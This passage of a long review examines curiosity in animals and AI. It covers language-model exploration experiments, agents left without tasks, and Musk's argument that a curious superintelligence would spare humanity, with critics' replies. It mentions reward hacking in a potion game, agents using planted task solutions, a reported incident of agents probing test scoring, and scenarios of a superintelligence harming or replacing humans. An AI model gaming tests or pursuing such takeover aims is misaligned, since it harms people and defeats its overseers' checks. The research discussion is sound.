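and estimated the two weights for each player. Using both terms predicted choices better than using either alone for 71 per cent of the players with a test to prepare for and 74 per cent of the others. Players who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families 64 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for players who mainly sought out activities they were bad at.

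This is good evidence that progress influences people's choices, but not that everyone is drawn to it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other. Individual weights varied so much that many players must have moved away from activities where their results were changing. The difference in mastery is also hard to interpret, because someone with a talent for the third family would make progress on it and might keep playing it because they enjoyed winning.

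Other experiments have had similar results. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children guess where characters were hiding. The children chose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and those who cared more about progress learned better. In an earlier study, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were learning more from it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the formula Poli and colleagues use for progress should count changes in either direction, as MAGELLAN does, and that new experiments are needed to distinguish between interpretations of progress.

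Some of what looks like curiosity may be a heuristic. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, found that people tended to choose unfamiliar options even when familiarity had no bearing on the outcome. They conclude that the brain uses novelty as a rough substitute for uncertainty, which in some situations makes people choose irrationally. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people are no less curious about something when they expect finding out to take more effort, though they may still decide it isn't worth the effort.

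### From animals to all learners

If curiosity evolved separately in very different animals, that would suggest that some common pressure favours it in learners. So far the evidence comes from mammals and birds, which may have inherited the preference for advance information from a shared ancestor, in which case they are only one example of its evolution. The goldfish result might suggest that the preference appeared after the split from fish, but one species tested on one kind of information can't establish that. Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing cuttlefish, whose lineage separated from ours about 500 million years ago. A preference for advance information in cuttlefish would be much stronger evidence of a common pressure than the same preference in another bird.

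Evidence from animals can't tell us about every possible learner. All animals that fly under their own power beat their wings, but aeroplanes fly without doing so. Every animal has evolved, has limited brainpower, and loses most of what it has learned when it dies. A machine that starts from a copy of a trained network avoids at least the last of these limits. Curiosity in animals gives us some reason to expect it in machines that share their limits, particularly machines that have to start with little knowledge and learn alone.

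The animal evidence is more informative about whether curiosity overrides other goals. The macaques gave up only a quarter of their water, rats lose interest in information when they have to give up too much for it, and people turned down more gambles as the risk of a shock increased. Pigeons and starlings give up far more, but a misfiring foraging rule explains their behaviour better than it explains the other species'. In the species with the strongest evidence of curiosity, it competes with thirst and the desire to avoid discomfort, as other wants do.

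People also differ greatly in how curious they are. Some devote their careers to research with no foreseeable use, while 57 of the 186 players who were free to do as they liked in the monster game mastered only one family. These differences do not show that a person could be highly intelligent with no curiosity at all, and the experiments did not test whether such people exist. Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from text that curious people wrote, and could pick up the habits of curiosity without being subject to the pressures that produced it.

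## Controlled tests of curiosity in language models

Developers train a language model to predict text, then usually reward it for completing tasks or for giving answers people prefer. They rarely reward curiosity, though CDE's bonus for surprising answers comes close. These models can write software, play unfamiliar games and discuss almost any subject, so they are a good test of the claim that every general learner is curious. If they show little curiosity, that counts against the claim. Signs of curiosity would be harder to interpret, because a model might only be imitating people.

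Most experiments so far test whether a model looks for information that would help with its task. A model can pass such a test without valuing knowledge for its own sake, and it can fail through incompetence.

### Slot machines and discovery games

The early results come from models that are now long outdated. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a slot-machine problem with five buttons. The best button paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The model usually had 100 presses, and its prompt included the results so far.

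In more than 60 per cent of runs with the simplest prompt and 500 presses, GPT-4 tried the best button only a few times before abandoning it. A greedy program that always presses the button with the best average so far fails in a similar way. If it starts by trying each button once, there is a 40 per cent chance that the best button pays nothing. If any other button has paid, that button's average stays above zero, so the program never returns to the best one. This happens in about 35 per cent of games.

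Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt. That prompt included a hint to explore, each button's average reward and an instruction to reason step by step. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as Thompson sampling. Without the averages, it failed. Even a reward maximiser with no curiosity would have explored in this game, so the failures show a lack of skill at exploring and are weak evidence of what the models valued.

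*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with 29,493 human players of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover up to 720 elements. Only about one in 75 combinations produces anything, so a player needs ideas about what might go together. The paper attributed the models' poor exploration to hasty decisions.

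Newer models have some of the same problems. *Failing to Explore* (January 2026) found that language models did worse on every task than simple programs that explore first and then use what they have found. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, it often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining tries nearby. *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026) tested Qwen3, OLMo and Gemini models on slot machines and found that the names of the options biased their exploration. Models with 8 billion parameters explored so little that the experimenters dropped them from the study.

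In October 2026, *Explore or Confirm?* tested five models on dividing a limited number of noisy measurements among options and then picking one. Exploration loss is the value a model missed because it never measured the best option, and selection loss is the value it missed by choosing the wrong option among those it had measured.

| Model | Released | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
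|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |

Each row's last three numbers add up to about 8.76, the value of the best option. The two newer models found better options than Gemini 2.5 Flash but were worse at recognising them, so all three had almost the same final results. The experimenters switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so the results don't show what these models can do when they reason for longer.

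### Solutions in plain view

In a slot-machine problem, a model has to work out that it should explore. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much easier test in an experiment from April, described in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put the complete solution to each task where an agent was likely to come across it, then recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether it used it. Opening the file was enough to count as use.

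The tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks. The ranges in the table cover all three models.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
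| AppWorld (errands in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, an agent might have to message the user's roommates. When it asked for help with the available commands, it saw one called "solution", with a note that the command "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this note in almost 98 per cent of runs but used the command in only about one run in 200.

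The agents could have used the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5 per cent of tasks without a solution file and 55.9 per cent with one. When the prompt told it to run the file, it completed 81.7 per cent.

The next table shows how often gpt-oss-120b used the solution under different conditions. All rows except the last are for Terminal-Bench.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
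| Raising the reasoning budget from low to high | 11% | 37% |
| Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it finds | 23% | 37% |
| Adding "Be curious" to an instruction to explore | 29% | 30% |
| Asking it to reflect when it first sees the solution | 37% | 53% |
| Telling it to find and run the solution file | 37% | 95% |
| Adding a file-editing tool (SWE-Bench) | 17% | 11% |

The instruction to be curious had almost no effect, while an instruction to look at every file helped much more. The second instruction also raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent, so looking around was useful in general.

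Agents with the editing tool solved more tasks but investigated the planted solution less. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to go straight to editing when they had such a tool. Narrow training had a similar effect. A version of Command A Reasoning trained on AppWorld's own tasks solved 44 per cent of them at the first attempt, against 35 per cent for a version trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. But the narrowly trained version used the planted solution in 3.7 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the other, and solved slightly fewer tasks when both had ten attempts at each.

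### Was it obedience?

The agents that ignored a solution might have been obedient rather than incurious. A user may not want an agent to explore beyond its task, and using the solution may be cheating, as it would be for a student who finds the answer sheet during an exam.

The Terminal-Bench results are hard to explain this way, because the standard prompt for those runs told agents to investigate all the files they discovered. An agent that left the solution file shut was disobeying its instructions. Reluctance to cheat doesn't explain much either. Agents opened the file about as often when the experimenters named it README.md, which doesn't suggest cheating. They also used the solution more when they had more time to reason, although the extra time should have given an agent that objected to cheating more chance to notice the problem.

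Engländer and colleagues also used GLM-4.7 to review what the agents wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution they didn't use, and found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50 per cent of these cases, mentioned it but did nothing in 45 per cent, and stated a preference for its own approach in 5 per cent. An agent's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced it, so this doesn't completely rule out a trained habit of avoiding answers.

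Obedience is more plausible in AppWorld, where the agent was given an errand and went straight to the phone commands. The two explanations would be easier to separate if some runs explicitly allowed the agent to use anything it found, without mentioning the solution.

Even if we set obedience aside, these results concern curiosity as a means to completing the task. The solution would have helped, so an agent that cared only about success and was good at estimating the value of information would have used one command to open the file. The models that left it unopened either misjudged its value or did not consider it. A strong general drive to investigate odd things would have led them to open it anyway, so the results are evidence against a strong drive of this kind in these models, though they don't rule out a weak one.

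### Choosing which potion to make

Agents with assigned tasks have a reason to ignore everything else, so Molinaro, August and colleagues let models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). They compared 175 people from an earlier experiment with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments. Each model did the task 50 times.

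The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Knowing some recipes helps with others. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, the player has 144 free turns. On each one, the player chooses any potion, tries a recipe and sees whether the flask fills. The player is then tested on all six potions. Neither the people nor the models knew about the test beforehand, and the people received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

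The researchers measured how often players got recipes right, how often they chose the same potion twice in a row, and how evenly they spread their choices. They measured evenness with entropy, which ranges from 0 for a player who always picks the same potion to 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The table gives averages.

| Player | Correct in free play | Correct in the test | Same potion again | Entropy of choices |
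|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and repeated it. In at least half its runs, it chose the same potion on all 144 turns. Its median test score was 17 per cent, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually kept choosing a potion it had not learned to make. It did better when the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions, though it still learned far less than people did.

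Encouraging GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its free-play score to 99 per cent but its test score to only 32 per cent, because it still repeated the same potion almost every time. Telling it to act like a university student in a psychology study made almost no difference.

The models had played a text version of the game, while people saw pictures on a screen. To check whether this mattered, Molinaro and colleagues had the newer GPT-5.4, on a medium reasoning setting, play a copy of the human version through a web browser. It got 27 per cent right in free play and 18 per cent in the test, and its choices had an entropy of 0.30. It still differed from people, tending to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked.

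Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. But the prompt said that this was a game about creating potions, and GPT-5 created a lot of potions. A paperclip maximiser would play in much the same way if it wanted full flasks and had no reason to expect a test. What makes the result relevant to curiosity is that people got nothing extra for learning either, and most of them learned several recipes anyway. (Other experiments suggest that people's choices partly follow their own learning progress.)

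Gemini 2.5 Pro makes it hard to reach a single verdict on language models. It learned all six recipes in nearly every run without being asked to. It might have something like a drive to learn, or it might have picked up from its training data that players are supposed to complete a game. Exploring used up only some empty flasks in this experiment. The game would become a payment test if it told the player that a new recipe would be of no use and then charged for each attempt at it.

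These results also cast doubt on the assumption in some open-ended learning systems that a language model shares human taste in tasks. Most of the models differed from people on nearly all the measures in this game, and they varied less from run to run than people varied from one another.

### Five criteria for a curious agent

Some researchers think that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an agent is curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, base their definition on how the agent works. They set out five criteria:

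1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the original observations have left the context window, the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once.
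5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four criteria is curious within a given task, and one that meets all five has open-ended curiosity. To qualify as curious, an agent studying a new material would have to keep several hypotheses about it, work out which experiment would best distinguish them, run that experiment, and use what it learned to choose the next. Thinking up varied experiments, running them in arbitrary order and recording the results would not be enough.

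Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current language model agents "explore stochastically". The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so its varied outputs all come from the same function. CDE fails the first criterion because its bonus measures only the model's own output. Agents that store lessons from earlier failures do not meet the third, because they still choose actions to complete the task. Systems like AlphaEvolve do not meet the fifth, because they depend on people to supply the problem.

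WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery come closer. WorldLLM keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them as it observes more, and chooses actions for the information they will provide. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, it meets the first four criteria without any change to the model's weights. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, then favours lines of inquiry that changed that confidence. In both systems, people designed the drive and built it around the language model.

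Amayuelas and colleagues consider an objection based on learning within the context window. An agent's predictions often improve as it reads the results of its actions, which looks like the progress that Schmidhuber's theory rewards. The researchers grant that this may satisfy the first two criteria, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions in order to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text leaves the window.

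Their argument from fixed weights is weaker than it looks, because an agent that follows a fixed rule can still be curious. KL-KSA, the ideal knowledge seeker, uses a fixed rule to choose its next action from everything it has observed. A language model with fixed weights could therefore be curious too. The fourth criterion also seems to concern memory more than motive, since a person who forgot everything each evening could still spend the day trying to find out how a clock works.

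That leaves the third criterion, which experimenters can test. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent several actions of similar value for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. This is the payment test with the agent giving up almost nothing for the information. They would also remove the agent's intrinsic reward and check that the preference disappears, but an ordinary language model has no separate reward to remove. For systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, they accept that we can conclude only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". This conclusion is more cautious than their headline claim and fits the evidence better.

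### Training models to explore

If ordinary training doesn't produce good explorers, developers can try to train for exploration directly. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training examples, including some in which files disappeared and came back in the middle of a task. None of the three made agents more likely to use the planted solutions.

Ye, Shi and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning in *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026). They first measured how well models explore when told to. Each agent had up to 100 steps in three text-based worlds, which involved household chores, science experiments and crafting objects. Its only task was to gather as much useful information as possible. The researchers listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and scored each agent on the share it found.

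Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 per cent on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3 per cent. Three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families found between 22 and 31 per cent. These scores measure how well a model explores when asked to, and a model with no wish to explore could still score well. Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points when the researchers gave it Claude Opus 4.5's notes on what it had found, but fell slightly when they gave it notes from the small models.

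The researchers then trained two small models with rewards for completing tasks, for exploring, or for both. When they combined the rewards, they used five task attempts for every exploration attempt. The table gives average success rates for agents that started the task immediately and for agents that explored first.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, at once | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, at once | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
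|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration reward only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Task reward only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both rewards | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Agents did better on tasks even when they were rewarded only for exploring during training. Combining exploration and task rewards beat task rewards alone by about 6 percentage points when the agent could explore first. In failed attempts, agents trained only with task rewards repeated actions 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error, while agents trained with both rewards repeated actions 25 per cent of the time and recovered from 20 per cent of errors.

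The exploration reward was based on how many items on the researchers' list the agent found, not on the agent's own learning or surprise, so it wasn't an intrinsic reward. The models learned a skill from it that they could use for any task. Nobody tested whether they would give up success at a task to explore more, so we don't know whether the reward also made them want to explore for its own sake.

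Training with task rewards alone more than tripled Qwen3-4B's success rate, but the share of items it found when exploring fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. A model can therefore become much more capable in worlds like those it trained in while becoming a worse explorer. When Ye and colleagues moved objects in the household world, altered the conditions for some actions and added distractions, the model trained only on tasks did much worse than it had before the changes. The model trained with both rewards had the smallest drop in performance when it could explore first.

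## What language model agents do without an assigned task

Ye and colleagues told their agents to explore, and Molinaro and colleagues gave theirs a game to play. If language models have a drive to learn, it should be easiest to see when they have no assigned task.

### Eighteen runs with no task

To find out what models do without an assigned task, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a loop with no end point. In each cycle, an agent could save and retrieve notes and message a human operator, who replied when it wrote. The agent's closing note for one cycle became its input for the next. It had no other tools, so it couldn't search the web or run the code it wrote. In the prompt, Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

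Six models each did three runs of ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents gave themselves projects, such as building a system for organising knowledge. In another four they ran experiments on themselves, and in the other seven they reflected philosophically on their own nature.

| Model | Temperature | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
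| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one of the Gemini runs, the agent first asked the operator about its purpose and learned that the point was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". It defined curiosity as an "internal drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information", chose emergence as its first topic and asked the operator for examples. By the seventh cycle, it had written a description of itself and designed a test of whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would start the ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it started by rereading its description of itself.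 It called this a "fascinating result" and decided to predict only the general type of its next action.

The agent asked a question, tested an answer and changed its method when the answer was wrong. A person who did this would seem curious. But Szeider's experiment had no comparison condition, and several of its features could have produced the same behaviour.

### The prompt, the operator and the loop

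The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. One of the o3 agents first set itself the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's phrase. It then designed an algorithm based on ant colonies. An agent that was good at following instructions might do the same even if it had no interests.

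The operator also influenced the runs. When one of the Opus agents loosely connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems to its own situation, the operator challenged the connection, and the agent switched from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent spent the end of its run on how being finite creates meaning. The Claude and Gemini agents wrote to the operator most often and were also the most inclined to study themselves. This could be because conversation encouraged introspection or because introspective agents were more likely to seek conversation.

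The agents had no way to stop, because the program restarted them after every response. Even a model with no drives would have filled ten cycles with text. The agents also had almost nothing to investigate, because the operator was their only source of new facts. The o3 agents sent the operator less than one message per run. An agent that badly wanted to learn might have asked more questions, although it might also have expected little from the answers.

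Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so three runs from the same prompt are hardly independent. This may explain some of the consistency that Szeider found in GPT-5, o3 and Opus. It can't explain all of it, since Grok ran at zero and followed a different pattern each time. Three runs are also too few to establish a fixed habit, because a model that chose projects 70 per cent of the time would choose them in all three runs about a third of the time.

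### Curious narrators

Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which a machine wakes up alone and wonders what it is. A model in Szeider's loop might be continuing such a story. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents wrote. In all three runs he describes in detail, models from three different companies began writing about emergence within the first few cycles. Shared training text about AI would explain this more easily than each model developing the same interest independently.

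In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models very short prompts with no topic and little context. The most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1 per cent of the time and mathematics 24.6 per cent, Llama wrote more literary text than anything else, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. The text often broke down into repeated phrases. Qwen's output is weak evidence that it is interested in multiple-choice questions, and the same caution should apply to a model that produces philosophy.

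Szeider (2026) maintains in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, the slides for a later talk, that with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model". But the agents had an operator to write to and a prompt that invited them to explore. *OpenLife* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a model's tendencies alone determine what its agents do. Six agents ran for a long time and exchanged messages with people and with one another. Their unprompted messages came to outnumber their replies, and the content of each agent's unprompted writing became easier to tell apart from the others'. Their experiences seem to have shaped their concerns, though an unprompted message is not necessarily an attempt to learn.

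### Agents with files to read

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, which gave agents something to investigate and changed one condition at a time. Ten models, most of them small or older, had access to folders of invented public records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. Some records contained gaps or problems that an attentive reader could find. An agent could list, read and write files, run simple programs, or finish at any time, with a limit of 50 turns. Each model ran 15 times for every combination of folder and prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.

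The three open-ended prompts were "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", and an instruction to explore and decide what to do. For comparison, other runs used either a request for a short summary of the files or a vaguer instruction.

| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced a file or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (three prompts together) | 96.9% | 18.7% |
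| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine of the models) | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

The agents were nearly twice as likely to read the records when they had no specific task. Finding this required comparing the open-ended runs with runs in which the agents had one.

The agents' next actions look less like curiosity. Across all the runs, they spent 84.1 per cent of their turns exploring, but they spent more than three times as many turns rereading files as reading a record for the first time. Each folder contained only nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so the agents soon ran out of new material. In 80.3 per cent of the open-ended runs, they continued until the limit without writing a file. One Mistral agent repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and ended by opening the introductory file it had read on its first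 turn. A reward based on learning progress would have been almost zero for this behaviour. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, said it understood them and finished on turn 9.

The agents may have been reading to find out what someone wanted from them, which would make the reading a means to an end. In 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, they stated that they needed an instruction, but the experiment gave them no way to ask for one. Agents that already have a task can also go to great lengths to get information for it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that a large incident involving OpenAI agents seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how a test was scored.

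Small changes in the wording of the prompt had large effects. In the folder about a college's courses, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs under the original prompts. Kozachek and Srivastava then replaced "Do what you want" with either "Do whatever you would like to do" or "It is entirely up to you what you do". The figure fell to 0 per cent with one replacement and rose to 100 per cent with the other. Szeider used a single wording throughout, so his counts might have been quite different with another.

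*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) reports informal observations of an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small model, that proposed its own tasks, solved them and saved notes for later runs. The agent explored the files around it only when its prompt encouraged it to be curious and read them, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs for recognising perfect numbers, all exercises that the paper notes are common in training data. It sometimes set itself the same task twice because it hadn't recorded that it had finished.

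### What developers have noticed

Kyle Fish, who studies model welfare at Anthropic, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that conversations between the company's Claude models tended to drift into a "spiritual bliss attractor state", with Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and pages containing only full stops. This happened in several experiments, including some that began with the models in conflict. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Fish says he was surprised to see it in very open-ended conversations that he had set up for other reasons. Two knowledge-seeking agents would have changed the subject once the conversation stopped giving them new information.

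Other models besides Claude also drift in this way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves or with other models. Models talking to their own copies settled into stable patterns that depended on the model, not the topic. In mixed pairs, some models pulled their partners towards their own style. Claude Haiku, for example, got others to comment on the conversation itself. Szeider's agents spent ten cycles reading their own earlier notes, so a slight leaning towards philosophy in the first cycle could have grown similarly.

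Developers also ask models which tasks they would prefer. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, this model's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model compared. It also tended to prefer tasks that left it more room to explore on its own. Its favourites included ethical dilemmas, questions about AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds. These preferences fit Szeider's observations of earlier Claude models, which suggests a lasting tendency. But the model may like hard problems without wanting to know the answers. Researchers could test this by offering it two equally difficult problems, one of which it has already solved.

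Asking a model whether it is curious would give little evidence either way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably. In Szeider's later experiment, four models rated how unpleasant they found an impossible task. A tool described as restoring their equilibrium lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale, although it did nothing, while a neutrally described tool had little effect. If a tool's description can change such a report, the Gemini agent's "sense of accomplishment" is poor evidence of what drove it.

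### Curiosity as part of a trained character

Companies now train their models to have a particular character. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the later stages of training aimed at "an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", which Anthropic publishes. When asked about its circumstances, the model often adds that its positive answers may be due only to its training.

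When a developer lists curiosity among the traits it wants in a model, the model's curious behaviour is partly a design choice, like the weight β on a game-playing agent's curiosity bonus. That makes the behaviour weak evidence that intelligence produces curiosity on its own. Training could also produce curious behaviour unintentionally. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer an assistant that sounds interested in their questions, the model will learn to sound interested.

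A drive that comes from character training can still be real, just as hunger is real even though it evolved. To find out how much of a model's curious behaviour this training explains, researchers could compare the model before and after the training, or train one copy to be inquisitive and another to be matter-of-fact. If both copies explored equally when left without a task, their trained characters would be unlikely to explain the behaviour.

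### What a comparison would add

In a better version of Szeider's experiment, some agents would get his prompt, others would get a prompt without the words about exploration, and a third group would get a prompt describing them as designed for routine maintenance. The operator would be absent or would send the same replies in every run. Agents would be free to stop, and they would have a supply of new material, familiar material and pure noise. The experimenters could also ask each model to write a story about an agent in this situation. If the fictional agent behaved just like the real one, the original run might show only what the model predicts such a story would contain. These tests need not be expensive, since Kozachek and Srivastava's 2,400 runs cost about $120.

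It is harder to test whether an agent will give something up in order to explore, because an agent with no task has nothing obvious to lose. Experimenters would first have to assign it a small job with a limited number of actions, so that looking at something irrelevant could leave the job unfinished.

Szeider's runs had no control group, but they show that a language model can keep up an investigation of its own choosing for ten cycles. They also allow a rough comparison between models. All six received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why o3 designed algorithms while Opus wrote about identity. But the study invited every agent to explore, so we can't tell from the results how many would have explored without an invitation.

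## Whether a curious superintelligence would spare humanity

Some people would welcome an AI whose main drive is to learn, because they expect it to find humans too interesting to destroy. Elon Musk has made this idea part of the safety plan of his AI company, xAI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the arguments for and against this idea are thought experiments without direct evidence.

### The hopeful argument

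Musk set out the idea at xAI's launch in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes his prediction that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". CMSWire reports that he thought all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. According to TechCentral, he preferred building a curious AI to programming morality into one, and called this the best safety plan he could come up with.

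Musk gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that understanding the universe takes minds, so a machine with that aim would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want to see how humanity's future turns out, since that future is part of the universe. Eliminating humanity, he said, would be "much less interesting" than watching it "grow and prosper". Killing everyone would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and the machine would lose whatever it could have learned from people. He added that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He described his argument as a matter of probabilities, not certainties.

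Extinction is permanent, so a machine that doesn't know what it will want to find out in a thousand years has a reason to keep the only civilisation it knows of. Earth also catches less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would give up almost no energy by leaving Earth alone.

Schmidhuber expects something similar from the kind of artificial curiosity he works on. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. According to a summary on the podcast site VoiceRank, he argues in another interview that this fascination would motivate AIs to protect life.

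But he doesn't expect the fascination to last. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, and would then learn more from other AIs. That fits his theory, in which something fully understood brings no more compression progress. In the long run, he relies on AIs being indifferent to humans. He told The Hindu that AIs would emigrate to space, where there is a billion times more sunlight, and have very little to do with people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he remarks that being smarter than ants doesn't make anyone kill them.

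A superintelligence's indifference to humans would do little to protect them if it wanted the land they live on. Schmidhuber concedes that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. Even a machine bound for space would need Earth's metals and energy to build its first rockets and factories.

### What curious people do to fruit flies

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He argued that a curious machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them.

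Even a machine that wanted to study happy people might not do so for long. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and, once they found out, went back to testing how long rats swim before they drown. Curious researchers also infected captive chimpanzees, the animals in Musk's example, with hepatitis to study the disease. The people who campaigned against such experiments mostly did so out of concern for the animals.

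Musk's comparison with rocks leaves out the other things a machine could do with the same atoms. Patel asked why the machine wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into, and Musk answered that many copies of one robot would add little. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that a machine that cared about variety could build robots different from one another. Alexander suggests that after studying humans for a thousand years, a machine might want to replace them with intelligent lizard-people. In their book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free humans are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

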